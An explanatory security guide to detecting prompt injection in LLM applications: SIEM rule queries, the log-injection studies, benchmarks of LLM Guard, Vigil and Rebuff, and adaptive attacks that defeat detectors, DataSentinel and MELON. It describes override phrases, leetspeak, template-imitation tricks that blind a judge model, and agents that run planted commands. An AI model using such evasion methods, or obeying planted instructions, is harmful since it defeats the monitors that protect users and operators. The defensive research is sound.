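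Bedrock delivers its invocation logs to Amazon's file storage or its logging service, and a collector fetches them from there. For file storage, Elastic recommends a queue that notifies the collector of each new file, because repeatedly listing all the files is slow and expensive. Delays at this step can cause rules to miss records. For example, a rule that searches only the last nine minutes of records will miss one that takes twelve minutes to arrive.

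Redaction should come before long-term storage, but it can stop a detection rule from working. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Prompt or Completion Containing Credentials* rule searches stored prompts and answers for access keys and private keys, so it misses any key that redaction has already removed. To avoid this, the company can have the redaction step log an event with the secret's type and keyed hash whenever it removes a secret, and raise the alert on that event.

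The collector or the SIEM then maps the records, renaming each field to match a common list. Elastic's list is the Elastic Common Schema (ECS), which it contributed to OpenTelemetry in 2023, and it copies important changes back into ECS. Elastic's *Generative AI fields now available in ECS* announced the `gen_ai` fields as a beta in version 9.1.0, subject to change like OpenTelemetry's own. Elastic's *Gen AI fields* lists nearly the same names as OpenTelemetry. The exception is the field for the provider's name, which ECS still calls `gen_ai.system`, OpenTelemetry's old name, so the mapping has to convert the current name to the old one.

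ECS also leaves out much of what a security rule needs. The `gen_ai` list has fields for the model, the agent, the tool's name and the token counts, but none for the message text, the tool's arguments, the conversation ID or a guardrail's verdict. For guardrails, Elastic points users to the general `rule` fields in ECS and `security_rule` in OpenTelemetry. A company has to define its own fields for the rest, such as those that start with `app.` in the queries below.

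Enrichment adds facts from other systems to a record. A model call's record may contain only an account ID, but the company's staff directory can add the person's name and department, or show that the account belongs to a program. Network and endpoint records can add the addresses that the agent's computer contacted and the program that opened each connection.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) showed that knowing which service a program connects to is important for finding AI agents a company didn't approve. The experiment ran synthetic agents on one Windows workstation alongside "behavioural twins", programs that acted the same way but connected to a service unrelated to AI. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. The paper's detector, which also identified the remote service, flagged none of them and found every agent in most runs. However, when a provider shared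 its network addresses with unrelated services, the detector could identify it only while the domain name was still in the computer's DNS cache, which was one to five minutes. A company should therefore record the domain name when the connection opens, because enrichment an hour later may be too late.

The SIEM stores the finished record in an index, a searchable collection of records, and runs its rules against the indexes on a schedule. If a rule's query returns anything, the SIEM creates an alert with a severity, a risk score and the user or machine concerned. Elastic attaches investigation and response steps to many of its rules to give the analyst on duty a starting point.

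### Repeated guardrail blocks from one identity

One blocked prompt tells an analyst very little, but several from the same account may come from someone refining an attack. This query is in ES|QL, Elastic's query language, in which each line passes its results to the next:

```
FROM logs-llm-*
| WHERE @timestamp > NOW() - 60 minutes
    AND app.guardrail.action == "blocked"
| STATS blocks = COUNT(*),
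        chats = COUNT_DISTINCT(app.conversation_id)
    BY user.id, service.name
| WHERE blocks >= 5
| SORT blocks DESC
```

The rule needs a time, a user ID, the application's name, a conversation ID and the guardrail's action. It selects the guardrail's blocks from the last hour, counts them for each user and application, and keeps any user with at least five.

The model for it is Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* (2024). It runs every 10 minutes, checks the previous 60 and alerts on more than one violation. This low threshold could give analysts many false alerts to review. Suppose a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts and an employee sends 20 prompts in an hour. The chance of two or more false blocks is 1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 1.7%. With 1,000 employees active, about 17 would trigger the rule every hour. A threshold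 of five would bring this almost to zero if false blocks were independent, but they aren't, because people tend to rephrase a refused question and try again.

Elastic says the likely causes of false alarms are user misunderstanding and overly strict policies. Splunk, which sells a competing SIEM, lists other causes for its prompt-injection rule: security staff testing the defences, training material about injection, and users quoting an attack to report it.

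Elastic's response steps include disabling or limiting the account during the investigation. The analyst should first find out where the blocked text came from, because in an indirect injection the account belongs to the victim, who may have opened the same malicious document five times. Locking that account would punish the employee and leave the document in place for the next reader. If the company records document IDs, a second version of the query can count blocks per document instead of per user.

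The rule also works only when a guardrail is in place. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* partly covers this gap by detecting repeated calls that bypassed the guardrail. Neither rule can detect an attack that the guardrail examined and let through, which is the kind of attack an assumed-breach posture is mainly meant to address.

### A new destination soon after untrusted content

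The second rule looks for the consequences of an injection, so it can work even when the guardrail has missed the injected text. An agent reads something written by an outsider and, within minutes, uses a tool to contact an address it has never used before. EQL, Elastic's language for events that happen in order, suits this pattern:

```
sequence by app.conversation_id with maxspan=10m
  [any where event.action == "content-read"
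     and app.content.source == "external"]
  [any where event.action == "tool-call"
     and app.tool.can_send == true
     and app.destination.is_new == true]
```

The two events must have the same conversation ID and fall within 10 minutes of each other. The source label is the one the application must record with each passage it retrieves. Enrichment sets `app.destination.is_new` by comparing the tool's destination with every domain the same agent contacted in the past 30 days.

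Elastic has published rules for parts of this pattern. *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* alerts when an AI tool on a Mac contacts a new domain outside a long list of familiar ones. *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* alerts when an AI tool encodes or compresses data and then uses the network. Neither rule checks whether the agent had just read untrusted text. Adding that condition should remove many false alarms.

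Elastic labels its new-domain rule as medium noise and expects false alerts when vendors change their infrastructure, package managers download software or developers try new integrations. A research agent would trigger even more, because its job is to visit one unfamiliar website after another. For that kind of agent, the rule is useful only for tools that can send substantial data, such as email or file upload, and limiting it to those tools would miss stolen text sent in a web address.

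Elastic's list of familiar domains is also a weakness because it includes several large hosting services where anyone can open an account, so data sent to an attacker's account there would raise no alert. EchoLeak would probably have escaped the rule too, because the employee's own program, rather than a tool, made the request, and the request went through a service on an approved domain. A company can cover some of these cases by recording each outside address that an assistant's answer causes the program to load and treating it as a tool call.

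An analyst who receives this alert should pause the agent and block its outgoing traffic before researching the domain, because a theft can finish in seconds and pausing one agent delays someone's work by only a few minutes. The analyst can then use the trace to see which document the agent read and, if the company kept the tool's arguments, what it sent. Elastic's later steps include checking whether other machines contacted the same domain and replacing any keys the agent used.

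### A jump in token use

A thief with a stolen API key, a hijacked agent stuck in a loop and a customer copying a model's answers in bulk all use more tokens than usual. The following query, which runs once an hour, compares each account's last full hour with its own previous two weeks:

```
FROM logs-llm-*
| WHERE @timestamp > NOW() - 14 days
| EVAL hour = DATE_TRUNC(1 hour, @timestamp),
       latest = DATE_TRUNC(1 hour, NOW()) - 1 hour
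| STATS tokens = SUM(gen_ai.usage.input_tokens)
               + SUM(gen_ai.usage.output_tokens)
    BY user.id, hour, latest
| EVAL recent = CASE(hour == latest, tokens),
       past = CASE(hour < latest, tokens)
| STATS now_tokens = MAX(recent),
        baseline = PERCENTILE(past, 95),
        active_hours = COUNT(past)
    BY user.id
| WHERE active_hours >= 40
    AND now_tokens > 3 * baseline
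    AND now_tokens > 200000
```

The query adds up each account's tokens by hour. The baseline is the 95th percentile of these totals, so the account used fewer tokens than this in 95% of its active hours. An account with a baseline of 100,000 triggers an alert when it uses more than 300,000 tokens in an hour. The last line stops an account that normally uses 500 tokens from triggering an alert at 2,000. All three thresholds are starting points for a company to adjust to its own traffic.

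This rule requires only a user ID, a time and token counts, so it works without stored prompts. If an application isn't instrumented, a company may be able to use the provider's records instead. Elastic's *openai fields* includes usage records for each organisation, project and API key. But if ten employees share a key, an hour of unusual use by one of them may not be noticeable in the total.

Long agent tasks will probably cause the most false alarms, because the agent resends its history with every call. Doubling the earlier example from 30 calls to 60 would raise its input from 465,000 tokens to 1,830,000, almost four times as many. Month-end reports and new software releases will also cause alerts. The numbers of calls and cached tokens help separate these cases from a real change in activity.

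The rule doesn't work for new accounts, which have no baseline, and it misses an attacker who increases use slowly enough for the increase to become part of the baseline. It also misses activity spread over many accounts. When the rule fires, the analyst should check whether the requests came from the usual network address and application. If either is new, the company should revoke the key and issue another, which takes minutes. If both are familiar, a message to the account's owner will often establish whether the use was legitimate.

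### How well such rules work

There appears to be no independent published measurement of how Elastic's AI rules perform in production. The closest available evidence is a controlled test in *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026). Maiorano wrote his own rules to search logged prompts for suspicious text, then tested them on prompts he had not used when writing the rules.

Maiorano's first version of the rules contained only keywords typical of attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and caught none of 50 harmful requests. He then added words for specific harms and patterns that paired an action with a harmful object. The new rules caught 30 of the 50 in a simple test program, but only 15 when he loaded them into OpenSearch, an open-source search system that began as a copy of Elastic's. He attributes the drop to having to remove part of the converted patterns, which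 OpenSearch rejected. The rules caught seven of a second set of 50 harmful requests.

They also flagged two of 26 harmless prompts, or 7.7%. The sample is so small that the true rate could be from about 1% to 25%, and some of the prompts were deliberately similar to attacks, which would raise the rate. But even at 1%, an application that receives 100,000 prompts a day would produce 1,000 false alerts, too many for anyone to read. These rules are therefore better as one input to a count, like the guardrail blocks above, than as separate alerts. Maiorano tested harmful requests, not prompt injections, so his figures are weak evidence of how many injections such rules would catch.

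In one of his failures, eight rules for web attacks raised no false alarms on 50 ordinary web records, but only because the conversion had left them unable to match properly. In a SIEM in daily use, a broken rule like this looks very accurate. The harmless test requests that reveal missing telemetry can also reveal broken rules, if each rule has a test that should trigger it.

### Field names in other systems

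Elastic's own rules don't always use the names in ECS. The Bedrock rules rely on names from the Bedrock integration, several of which are missing from the ECS list:

| Information | OpenTelemetry | ECS `gen_ai` list | Elastic's Bedrock rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requested model | `gen_ai.request.model` | `gen_ai.request.model` | `gen_ai.request.model.id` |
| Prompt text | `gen_ai.input.messages` | none | `gen_ai.prompt` |
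| Guardrail violation | `security_rule` fields | none (use `rule`) | `gen_ai.compliance.violation_detected` |

A company that sends OpenTelemetry data to Elastic and enables the published Bedrock rules will therefore get no protection from them until someone rewrites the queries or maps the fields.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a vendor-neutral list of field names for security events. Tenzir's *ai operation* reproduces OCSF's additions for AI, which are one object that describes the model and another that describes the context of the messages, such as the protocol, roles and session. According to lmodel, which republishes the schema, these objects attach to existing event types, such as an API call or the start of a program. This makes it easier to search AI activity together with everything else on a machine.

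Tenzir's *ai model* shows that the model object has separate fields for the model's name and version, while OpenTelemetry often records both in one string. A converter has to split `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` into `gpt-4o` and a date. If it copies the whole string into the name field, an exact search for `gpt-4o` will miss the record.

Google's SIEM describes the AI system itself rather than each call to it. Google Cloud's *Ai* defines an object with an identifier, a session ID, a type, a list of software and a list of owners. The object can represent either a model that generated content or an agent that took an action. The owners are useful because an analyst with an urgent alert needs to know whom to contact. Splunk's finding for an injection identifies the machine, whereas Elastic's guardrail rule groups its results by user. A company that runs both therefore needs a record of who was using which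 machine to tell that two alerts are about the same incident.

### What storing prompts costs

Storing message text costs money, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* warns that sending it can slow the application. To estimate roughly when the storage cost becomes serious, assume that 1,000 employees each give an agent 10 tasks a day on 250 days a year, and that each task is the 30-call example with 465,000 input tokens. Assume also that each token takes four bytes of text, that the other fields of each call take 2,000 bytes, and that loading a gigabyte and keeping it for a year costs an illustrative $2.

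| What the company keeps | Per day | Per year | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fields without text | 0.6 GB | 150 GB | $300 |
| Full input text of every call | 18.6 GB | 4,650 GB | $9,300 |
| Each piece of text once | 1.2 GB | 300 GB | $600 |

At this price, storing the full text is affordable for an office assistant, and privacy is a better reason than cost to restrict it. For a public product with 100,000 equally active users, full text would cost $930,000 a year, while storing each message only once would cost $60,000. The application can do this by storing each message under its hash and listing the hashes in the record of each call, which lets an investigator rebuild any prompt exactly. Actual prices vary widely. Compression would reduce the storage needed for repeated text, but a vendor that charges by the volume it receives may still charge for every copy.

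### Attacker-written text in the logs

Many SIEMs now include a language model that summarises alerts or suggests a response. Its input includes text that attackers wrote. For example, a web server logs the URL a visitor requests and the browser's user-agent string, and an attacker can put any words in either. The attacker needs no account or access to the SIEM, because the defender's own collector sends the text there.

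*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) reports a test of how often such text changes a model's judgement. Pandey and Bhujang gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, synthetic logs of attacks such as SQL injection, with an instruction planted in each. In every condition, they counted how many of 120 malicious logs the model misjudged.

Direct orders to ignore previous instructions never made the model classify an attack as harmless, but text that appeared to come from a member of the security team did so 68% of the time. Marking each log field as untrusted data cut this to 15%. Summaries were more vulnerable. When the planted text imitated the end of the log followed by a verdict, 96% of summaries left out the attack, played it down or declared it harmless. Restricting the model to prepared wording reduced this to 38%.

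Pandey and Bhujang report that the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% with their strongest defence. The average understates the risk because it includes kinds of attack that almost always failed, and an attacker would choose one that works. On the other hand, current models may resist attacks better than GPT-4o-mini, and real logs are messier than synthetic ones. In *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour, a researcher at Salesforce, examined which attacker-written fields get into a production SIEM and reach the agents that read from it.

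LevelBlue, a security company, demonstrated log injection against AI agents in three settings, including one that summarised Windows event logs. LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* later named Microsoft as the vendor in the Windows case and reported that Microsoft did not consider the issue serious enough for immediate servicing. That judgement is reasonable if analysts also read the original events, but not if they use the summary to choose which events to open.

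The danger is greater when the model can act. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models cloud logs containing planted commands, along with tools that appeared to run commands but only recorded them. When the prompt allowed the models to fix problems, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B tried to run the planted command in 86.2% of trials and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When told only to investigate and report, most of the models never tried to run it, but Llama still did in 30% of trials. Sonnet did, however, try to run some other command that Shah classed as dangerous in 19.4% of trials.

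Shah also ran the 32 hostile logs through commercial injection detectors. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one and Google's Model Armor flagged none, although both detected the same instructions without the surrounding log text. Companies should therefore not rely on a detector to make logs safe for a model to read. Shah recommends giving the agent read-only tools, requiring a person to confirm any change, and checking each proposed command against fixed rules. For summaries, Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the log fields behind any verdict that activity is harmless, and that a person review the case before anyone dismisses it. The SIEM's ordinary rules should also keep raising alerts regardless of the model's verdict, because instructions hidden in a prompt don't affect a query that only counts blocked prompts.

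## LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff: how prompt-injection detectors work

The SIEM rules above that count blocked prompts depend on a prompt-injection detector to flag those prompts. Three open-source tools, LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff, cover the four main techniques: word and pattern rules, a trained classifier, similarity to stored attacks, and a second language model used as a judge. Each tool runs one or more scanners, each applying one technique.

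All three tools are now old. LLM Guard's code has been archived and unmaintained since 9 July 2026, according to the vendor MintMCP, and Rebuff's since May 2025, according to the software directory AppSec Santa. RepositoryStats lists Vigil's latest release as December 2023, and its creator, Adam Swanda, told Help Net Security that he wouldn't expect anyone to use it directly in production. The tools are still useful for explaining detectors because their code is public and Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, measured most of their scanners separately.

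### Where a detector can sit

An application can check text when a user submits it, when retrieval copies a document into the prompt, when a tool returns a result, and when the model produces an answer. A check on the user's message can catch direct injection, but it runs too early to catch an injection in an email that retrieval adds afterwards. A check on the output looks for results of an attack, such as a leaked secret or a malicious link.

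Microsoft's Prompt Shields detector runs two checks. One looks for attempts in user input to get around the system prompt. The other looks for hidden instructions in documents and tool results, such as a line telling the model to announce on the company blog that its security has failed. The operator chooses whether each check blocks the text or only annotates it. Each result includes two values, `detected` and `filtered`. A company should log both, because if `detected` is true and `filtered` is false, the detector flagged the text and the application used it anyway.

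Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a similar choice. In "Inspect only" mode, the service logs a suspicious prompt or response and lets it through. "Inspect and block" mode also returns a verdict that the application or gateway must enforce. Google recommends starting with "Inspect only", which is useless unless the company has turned on logging. A developer who calls Model Armor directly through its API gets only a verdict and must write the code that acts on it.

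A detector's coverage depends on how a company connects it. According to Google Cloud, when Model Armor protects Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, it checks only the user's first prompt and the final answer. A hostile tool result in between reaches the model unchecked. Model Armor also checks each text separately, so it can't recognise an attack spread over several messages, and it doesn't decode text in formats such as Base64.

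Agents need many more checks than chatbots. Google's default quota is 1,200 Model Armor requests a minute for each project. If an agent makes 30 model calls per task and the application checks the text before and after each one, the quota covers 20 tasks a minute. Above that rate the service returns errors, so the developer has to decide in advance whether the application waits, refuses the request or continues without a check.

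### The experiment

Gakh and Bahsi built a small assistant that could list and read documents. It ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. They attacked the assistant with prompt leaks, which are prompt injections that make a model reveal its system prompt. An attacker can use a leaked system prompt to copy the product or plan a further attack.

The attacks used five methods: asking directly for the system prompt, telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, putting a long run of repeated characters before the request, demanding that the answer begin with an agreeable phrase, and replacing some letters with similar-looking symbols (leetspeak). Gakh and Bahsi used these methods alone and in combination to make 11 classes of attack, each containing 1,000 attacks that had worked against the assistant. They also wrote 1,000 harmless prompts.

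The 11,000 attacks are less varied than their number suggests. Gakh (2024) produced many attacks by swapping synonyms into a few hand-written templates, as he describes in *Performance Comparison of Early Prompt Injection Detection Solutions*, a master's thesis on an earlier round of the work. The recall figures therefore measure how well a scanner recognises a few families of attack. The thesis used only 50 harmless prompts, too few to measure a false positive rate well, so the later set of 1,000 is a large improvement.

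Most scanners return a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a prompt counts as an attack. Gakh and Bahsi had to choose thresholds carefully because their data contained 11 attacks for every harmless prompt. A scanner that flagged everything would have had a recall of 1 and a precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) of 11/12. Its F1 score, a common average of the two, would have been an impressive 0.957. They therefore used a version that gives precision more weight:

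F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), with β = 1/11

They set several thresholds by maximising this score on the same prompts they used to report the results, which makes those results somewhat optimistic. The main results for individual scanners were:

| Technique | Scanner and setting | Recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word and pattern rules | Vigil | 0.248 | 0.000 |
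| | Rebuff | 0.33 | 0.000 |
| Trained classifier | LLM Guard, whole prompt | 0.999 | 0.127 |
| | LLM Guard, sentence by sentence | 1.000 | 0.157 |
| | Vigil, threshold 0.98 | 0.986 | 0.050 |
| | Vigil, threshold 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.014 |
| Similarity to stored attacks | Vigil | 0.859 | 0.010 |
| | Rebuff | 0.875 | 0.007 |
| | Rebuff, with leetspeak examples added | 0.930 | 0.006 |
| Second model as judge | Rebuff with GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.914 | 0.499 |
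| | Rebuff with GPT-4o | 0.868 | 0.021 |

### Word and pattern rules

Vigil's rules are written in YARA, a language that security teams use to describe patterns in malicious files. Most of the relevant rules match commands to ignore previous instructions. Seven of the 11 attack classes contain such a command, but leetspeak changes the letters in four of them, so the rules can match only the other three, or 27% of the attacks. The rules caught slightly fewer, 24.8%, because they didn't include the verb "disobey".

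Rebuff's version compares the prompt with a list of known phrases and scores partial matches, so it also caught some of the leetspeak attacks, with scores just above the threshold. Its recall was only 0.33, and it was much slower than Vigil's. Adding more words would help catch known attacks, but attackers can use synonyms that aren't on the list.

Neither set of rules flagged any of the 1,000 harmless prompts. A match is therefore fairly strong evidence of an attack, at least if the application's users have no reason to discuss prompt injection, but the absence of a match is very weak evidence that a prompt is harmless.

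### Trained classifiers

LLM Guard and Vigil both used a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories. Protect AI, LLM Guard's developer, had trained it on prompt injections and ordinary prompts to estimate the probability that a text is an injection. LLM Guard compared this probability with a fixed threshold of 0.92 and returned only 0 or 1. Vigil returned the probability itself, so an operator could choose the threshold.

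Using the same classifier, LLM Guard flagged 127 of 1,000 harmless prompts, while Vigil, with a threshold of 0.999, flagged 14. Vigil's higher threshold also raised the number of missed attacks from about 11 to about 350 out of 11,000, a tradeoff many operators would accept.

Current products often return a score because some harmless requests, such as creative writing, look like injections. For example, Cloudflare, which screens traffic to websites, scores each prompt from 1 to 99. A low score means a likely attack, the reverse of Vigil's scale, so a SIEM rule copied from one system to the other would flag the wrong prompts.

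LLM Guard could also check each sentence separately. This caught the few remaining attacks but raised the false positive rate to 0.157, probably because every sentence in a long prompt is another chance for a false alarm.

Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* says the classifier handles only English and doesn't detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training. It also warns of false positives on system prompts. Even on English injections, a recall near 1 may not carry over to other data. In an unreviewed model card, NSPL reports that the same classifier had a recall of 36.7% on another public test set. NSPL raised this to 81.7% by training the classifier further on examples from the same collection. The test was small, but it suggests that a classifier, too, does best on attacks like those in its training data.

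### Similarity to stored attacks

A similarity scanner compares each new prompt with a database of known attacks and flags the prompt if the nearest attack is close enough. To compare texts, it converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions, so the scanner measures the cosine distance between two embeddings a and b, which is 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

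In an example from Vigil's *Security scanner for LLM prompts*, the input "Ignore previous instructions" has a distance of almost zero from the identical stored sentence and 0.03 from "Ignore earlier instructions". With the threshold of about 0.17 that Gakh and Bahsi used, Vigil would flag both phrases.

The database contained attacks that told the model to ignore its instructions and others that asked it to play a role. Vigil's scanner caught every attack that used the "ignore" method alone. It also caught 85.9% of direct requests for the system prompt, so it could recognise some attacks of types that weren't in the database. But it caught only 55.9% of the same requests when they were written in leetspeak, and 62.5% when they were preceded by repeated characters.

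Gakh and Bahsi then added leetspeak examples to Rebuff's database. Its recall on direct requests rose from 71.8% to 99.7% for those in leetspeak, but only from 71.2% to 75.9% for those with repeated characters. Similarity search therefore works well against repeats of a known attack, but a company has to see a new kind of attack before it can store an example.

Both tools can add attacks to the database automatically. Pienaar and Anver, in *Rebuff*, call their tool "self-hardening" for this reason. But if a tool stores a harmless prompt by mistake, it will flag similar harmless prompts from then on. Gakh and Bahsi turned the feature off during their tests. If only the classifier has flagged a prompt, they advise having a person check it before it is stored.

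### A second model as judge

Rebuff also uses a general-purpose language model to score the prompt. The application pastes the user's text into a template containing a description of the task, scored examples and a request for a number between 0 and 1. Guardrails AI's *Prompt Injection Detector* uses the same technique and by default rejects any prompt that scores above 0.8.

The results depended heavily on which model judged the prompts. GPT-3.5-turbo flagged half of the harmless prompts, which Gakh and Bahsi attribute to its training because it couldn't explain the term "prompt injection" when they asked. GPT-4o flagged only 2.1% of harmless prompts and had a recall of 0.868. Rebuff's default threshold of 0.9 removed the false positives but cut the recall to 0.638.

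A judge also reads the attacker's text, so an injection can work on it too. Some of the attacks made GPT-3.5-turbo reply with an agreeable phrase, or with its own instructions, instead of a number. Rebuff's code couldn't handle these replies, and Gakh and Bahsi counted them as detections when calculating the results. Counting such replies as detections is a sensible default for any judge, because an answer in the wrong format may be a sign of an attack.

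Gakh and Bahsi then found a more serious weakness. When they added text imitating the layout of Rebuff's template to an attack, the judge scored a harmless phrase instead of the attack and returned 0. The same message still made the assistant reveal its system prompt, even with GPT-4o as the judge. They recommend removing line breaks and anything that looks like a template label from the user's text before it reaches the judge. This should make the trick harder but cannot rule it out.

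### From scanners to alerts

Each tool also has a policy for combining its scanners. Rebuff flags a prompt if any scanner does, which raises recall but accumulates false positives from all of them. In the experiment, Vigil flagged a prompt if both the classifier and the similarity scanner flagged it, or if a pattern rule or canary word triggered an alert. Requiring the classifier and similarity scanner to agree removed every false positive, but it also made Vigil miss many attacks that the classifier had caught, because the database contained nothing similar.

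LLM Guard, with its single scanner, had a recall of 0.999 and a false positive rate of 0.127. Rebuff had a recall of 0.981 and a false positive rate of 0.034, and Vigil had 0.838 and 0.000. The Rebuff figures are for an improved version with GPT-4o as judge, a tuned threshold and a modified canary-word check, so a company that installed Rebuff as published would have had worse results.

Real traffic contains far fewer attacks than the test data did. Suppose an application receives 100,000 prompts a day and 10 of them are attacks. With a false-positive rate of 12.7%, LLM Guard would flag about 12,700 of the harmless prompts. At one minute per alert, analysts would need more than 210 hours to read one day's alerts.

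| Tool | Real attacks flagged per day | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM Guard | 10.0 | 12,700 | 0.08% |
| Rebuff | 9.8 | 3,400 | 0.3% |
| Vigil | 8.4 | 0 to about 300 | at least 2.7% |

In the test data, about 99% of the prompts LLM Guard flagged were attacks. This figure, the detector's precision, changes with the proportion of attacks in the data, even if the detector stays the same. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what proportion of the test prompts were attacks.

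The range for Vigil comes from the rule of three. If a detector's true false positive rate is p, the chance of no false positives among 1,000 independent harmless prompts is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/1,000, so the result is compatible at 95% confidence with rates up to 0.3%, or about 300 false alarms a day. If false positives from the classifier and the similarity scanner were independent, the expected rate would be 0.050 × 0.010 = 0.05%, or 50 false alarms a day. The true figure is probably higher, because a harmless prompt that quotes an attack is likely to trigger both.

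Gakh and Bahsi also tried their own policy, which combined scanners from Vigil and Rebuff. It flagged a prompt if a pattern rule, the similarity scanner or a canary word raised an alarm, or if the classifier and the judge both did. This matched Rebuff's recall of 0.981 and cut the false positive rate to 0.016. It would still produce about 1,600 false alarms a day and require running two models on each prompt.

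Like Maiorano's keyword rules, these tools, with the possible exception of Vigil, are more useful as one signal among several than as a source of separate alerts. Suppose Rebuff flags 3.4% of harmless prompts, and one harmless prompt in 1,000 leads an agent to contact a new address. If the two events are independent, only three or four harmless prompts a day will trigger both signals, which is few enough for an analyst to investigate.

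Blocking causes a different problem, because false positives interrupt users. LLM Guard would refuse about one harmless prompt in eight. The problem is worse for agents, because a detector may check many tool results during one task. If a detector with Rebuff's false positive rate checked 30 harmless results, the chance of at least one false block would be 1 − 0.966³⁰, or about 65%, assuming independent errors. An application can reduce false blocks by using a strict threshold to block and a looser one to log. For injections, Google suggests the medium setting in most applications and the high setting, which flags only near-certain attacks, for Gemini Enterprise.

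A company can estimate the false positive rate on its own traffic by running the detector in log-only mode. When attacks are as rare as in this example, almost everything the detector flags is harmless, so the share of prompts it flags is close to its false positive rate. The company would need about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to show, at 95% confidence, that the detector would raise no more than 10 false alarms a day in this application. Logging ordinary traffic gives almost no information about recall, so measuring recall requires a set of known attacks.

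### How far the recall figures apply

Gakh and Bahsi tested one kind of attack against one application with a short system prompt. The user typed every attack, so the experiment did not measure indirect injection. In indirect injection, the hostile text may be one line in a long document, as in the logs Shah used against commercial detectors.

The target model was also old. When Gakh and Bahsi ran the same 11,000 attacks against newer models, about 2% worked on GPT-4o and 19% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of the attacks that detectors caught in this experiment would therefore have failed against a newer model. The attacks that still worked against Claude were mostly simple, including direct requests, leetspeak and repeated characters. Those three classes also accounted for most of the attacks that the GPT-4o judge missed. If a company had used that judge to protect Claude, the judge's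 recall on working attacks might have been well below 0.868.

The main test used attacks that were not adapted to the detectors. Only the text aimed at Rebuff's judge was adapted, and in manual tests it got past a scanner that had caught 87% of the ordinary attacks.

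## Prompt-injection detectors against attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker changes a failed attempt and tries again, and may know how the defence works. Security researchers usually assume attackers know a system's design, because designs leak and anyone can buy a product and study it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied this standard to 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but the team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

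### The search and the contest

Four of the 12 defences were detectors that screen text. Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent performs office tasks with simulated tools while reading text that an attacker has planted. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instruction, for example by emailing an outsider.

Their automated attacker was a search program. A language model proposed several versions of the planted text, and the program ran the agent on each one. It recorded what the agent did, whether the detector flagged the text, and the detector's confidence. A second model scored each version from 1 to 10 for its progress towards the attacker's goal. The program then gave the first model a selection of past attempts to improve on, and repeated the process for up to 800 tries.

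Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote the planted text, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and learned whether each attack had worked. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

These are the search program's results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, as the agent:

| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median tries to first success | User tasks completed |
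| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

LLM Guard uses Protect AI's detector as its classifier, and PromptGuard comes from Meta. The medians exclude cases that the search never solved. Many of the successful texts read like ordinary workplace notes, so a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag many real notes.

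The choice of agent mattered at least as much as the choice of detector. The search succeeded in 75% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no detector and in 90% against Gemini protected by Model Armor. Adding PromptGuard to GPT-5 Mini did not change the success rate, while adding PIGuard lowered it to 49%.

### Defences that rely on a secret

Two of the other defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. DataSentinel uses a separate detector model trained to be especially sensitive to injections. It gives this model each document, together with a secret key and an instruction to repeat the key and ignore the document. If the reply doesn't contain the key, the model has probably followed instructions in the document instead, so DataSentinel flags the document.

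A text gets past DataSentinel if it redirects the main model but leaves the detector model able to repeat the key. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model to write such texts. In their test, the application asked the main model to do one task, such as judging whether a message was positive or negative, and the attacker tried to make it do another, such as identifying spam. The main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence, and DataSentinel missed the attack every time. The attacking model had an unusual advantage in training, because its score reflected how likely the detector model was to repeat the key.

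MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a secret, neutral request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the instruction for that call probably came from the tool results, so MELON flags the call.

With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, because it happened to find texts that caused the tool call only in the first run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search full details of MELON's design, the rate rose to 95%.

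### What the attacker could see

The search program used the detector's confidence score to identify failed attempts that had come closer to passing. Most real attackers don't have that score, because a deployed application can return a plain refusal or nothing at all. Nasr and colleagues report no search without the score, so it is unclear how much of the 90% depends on it.

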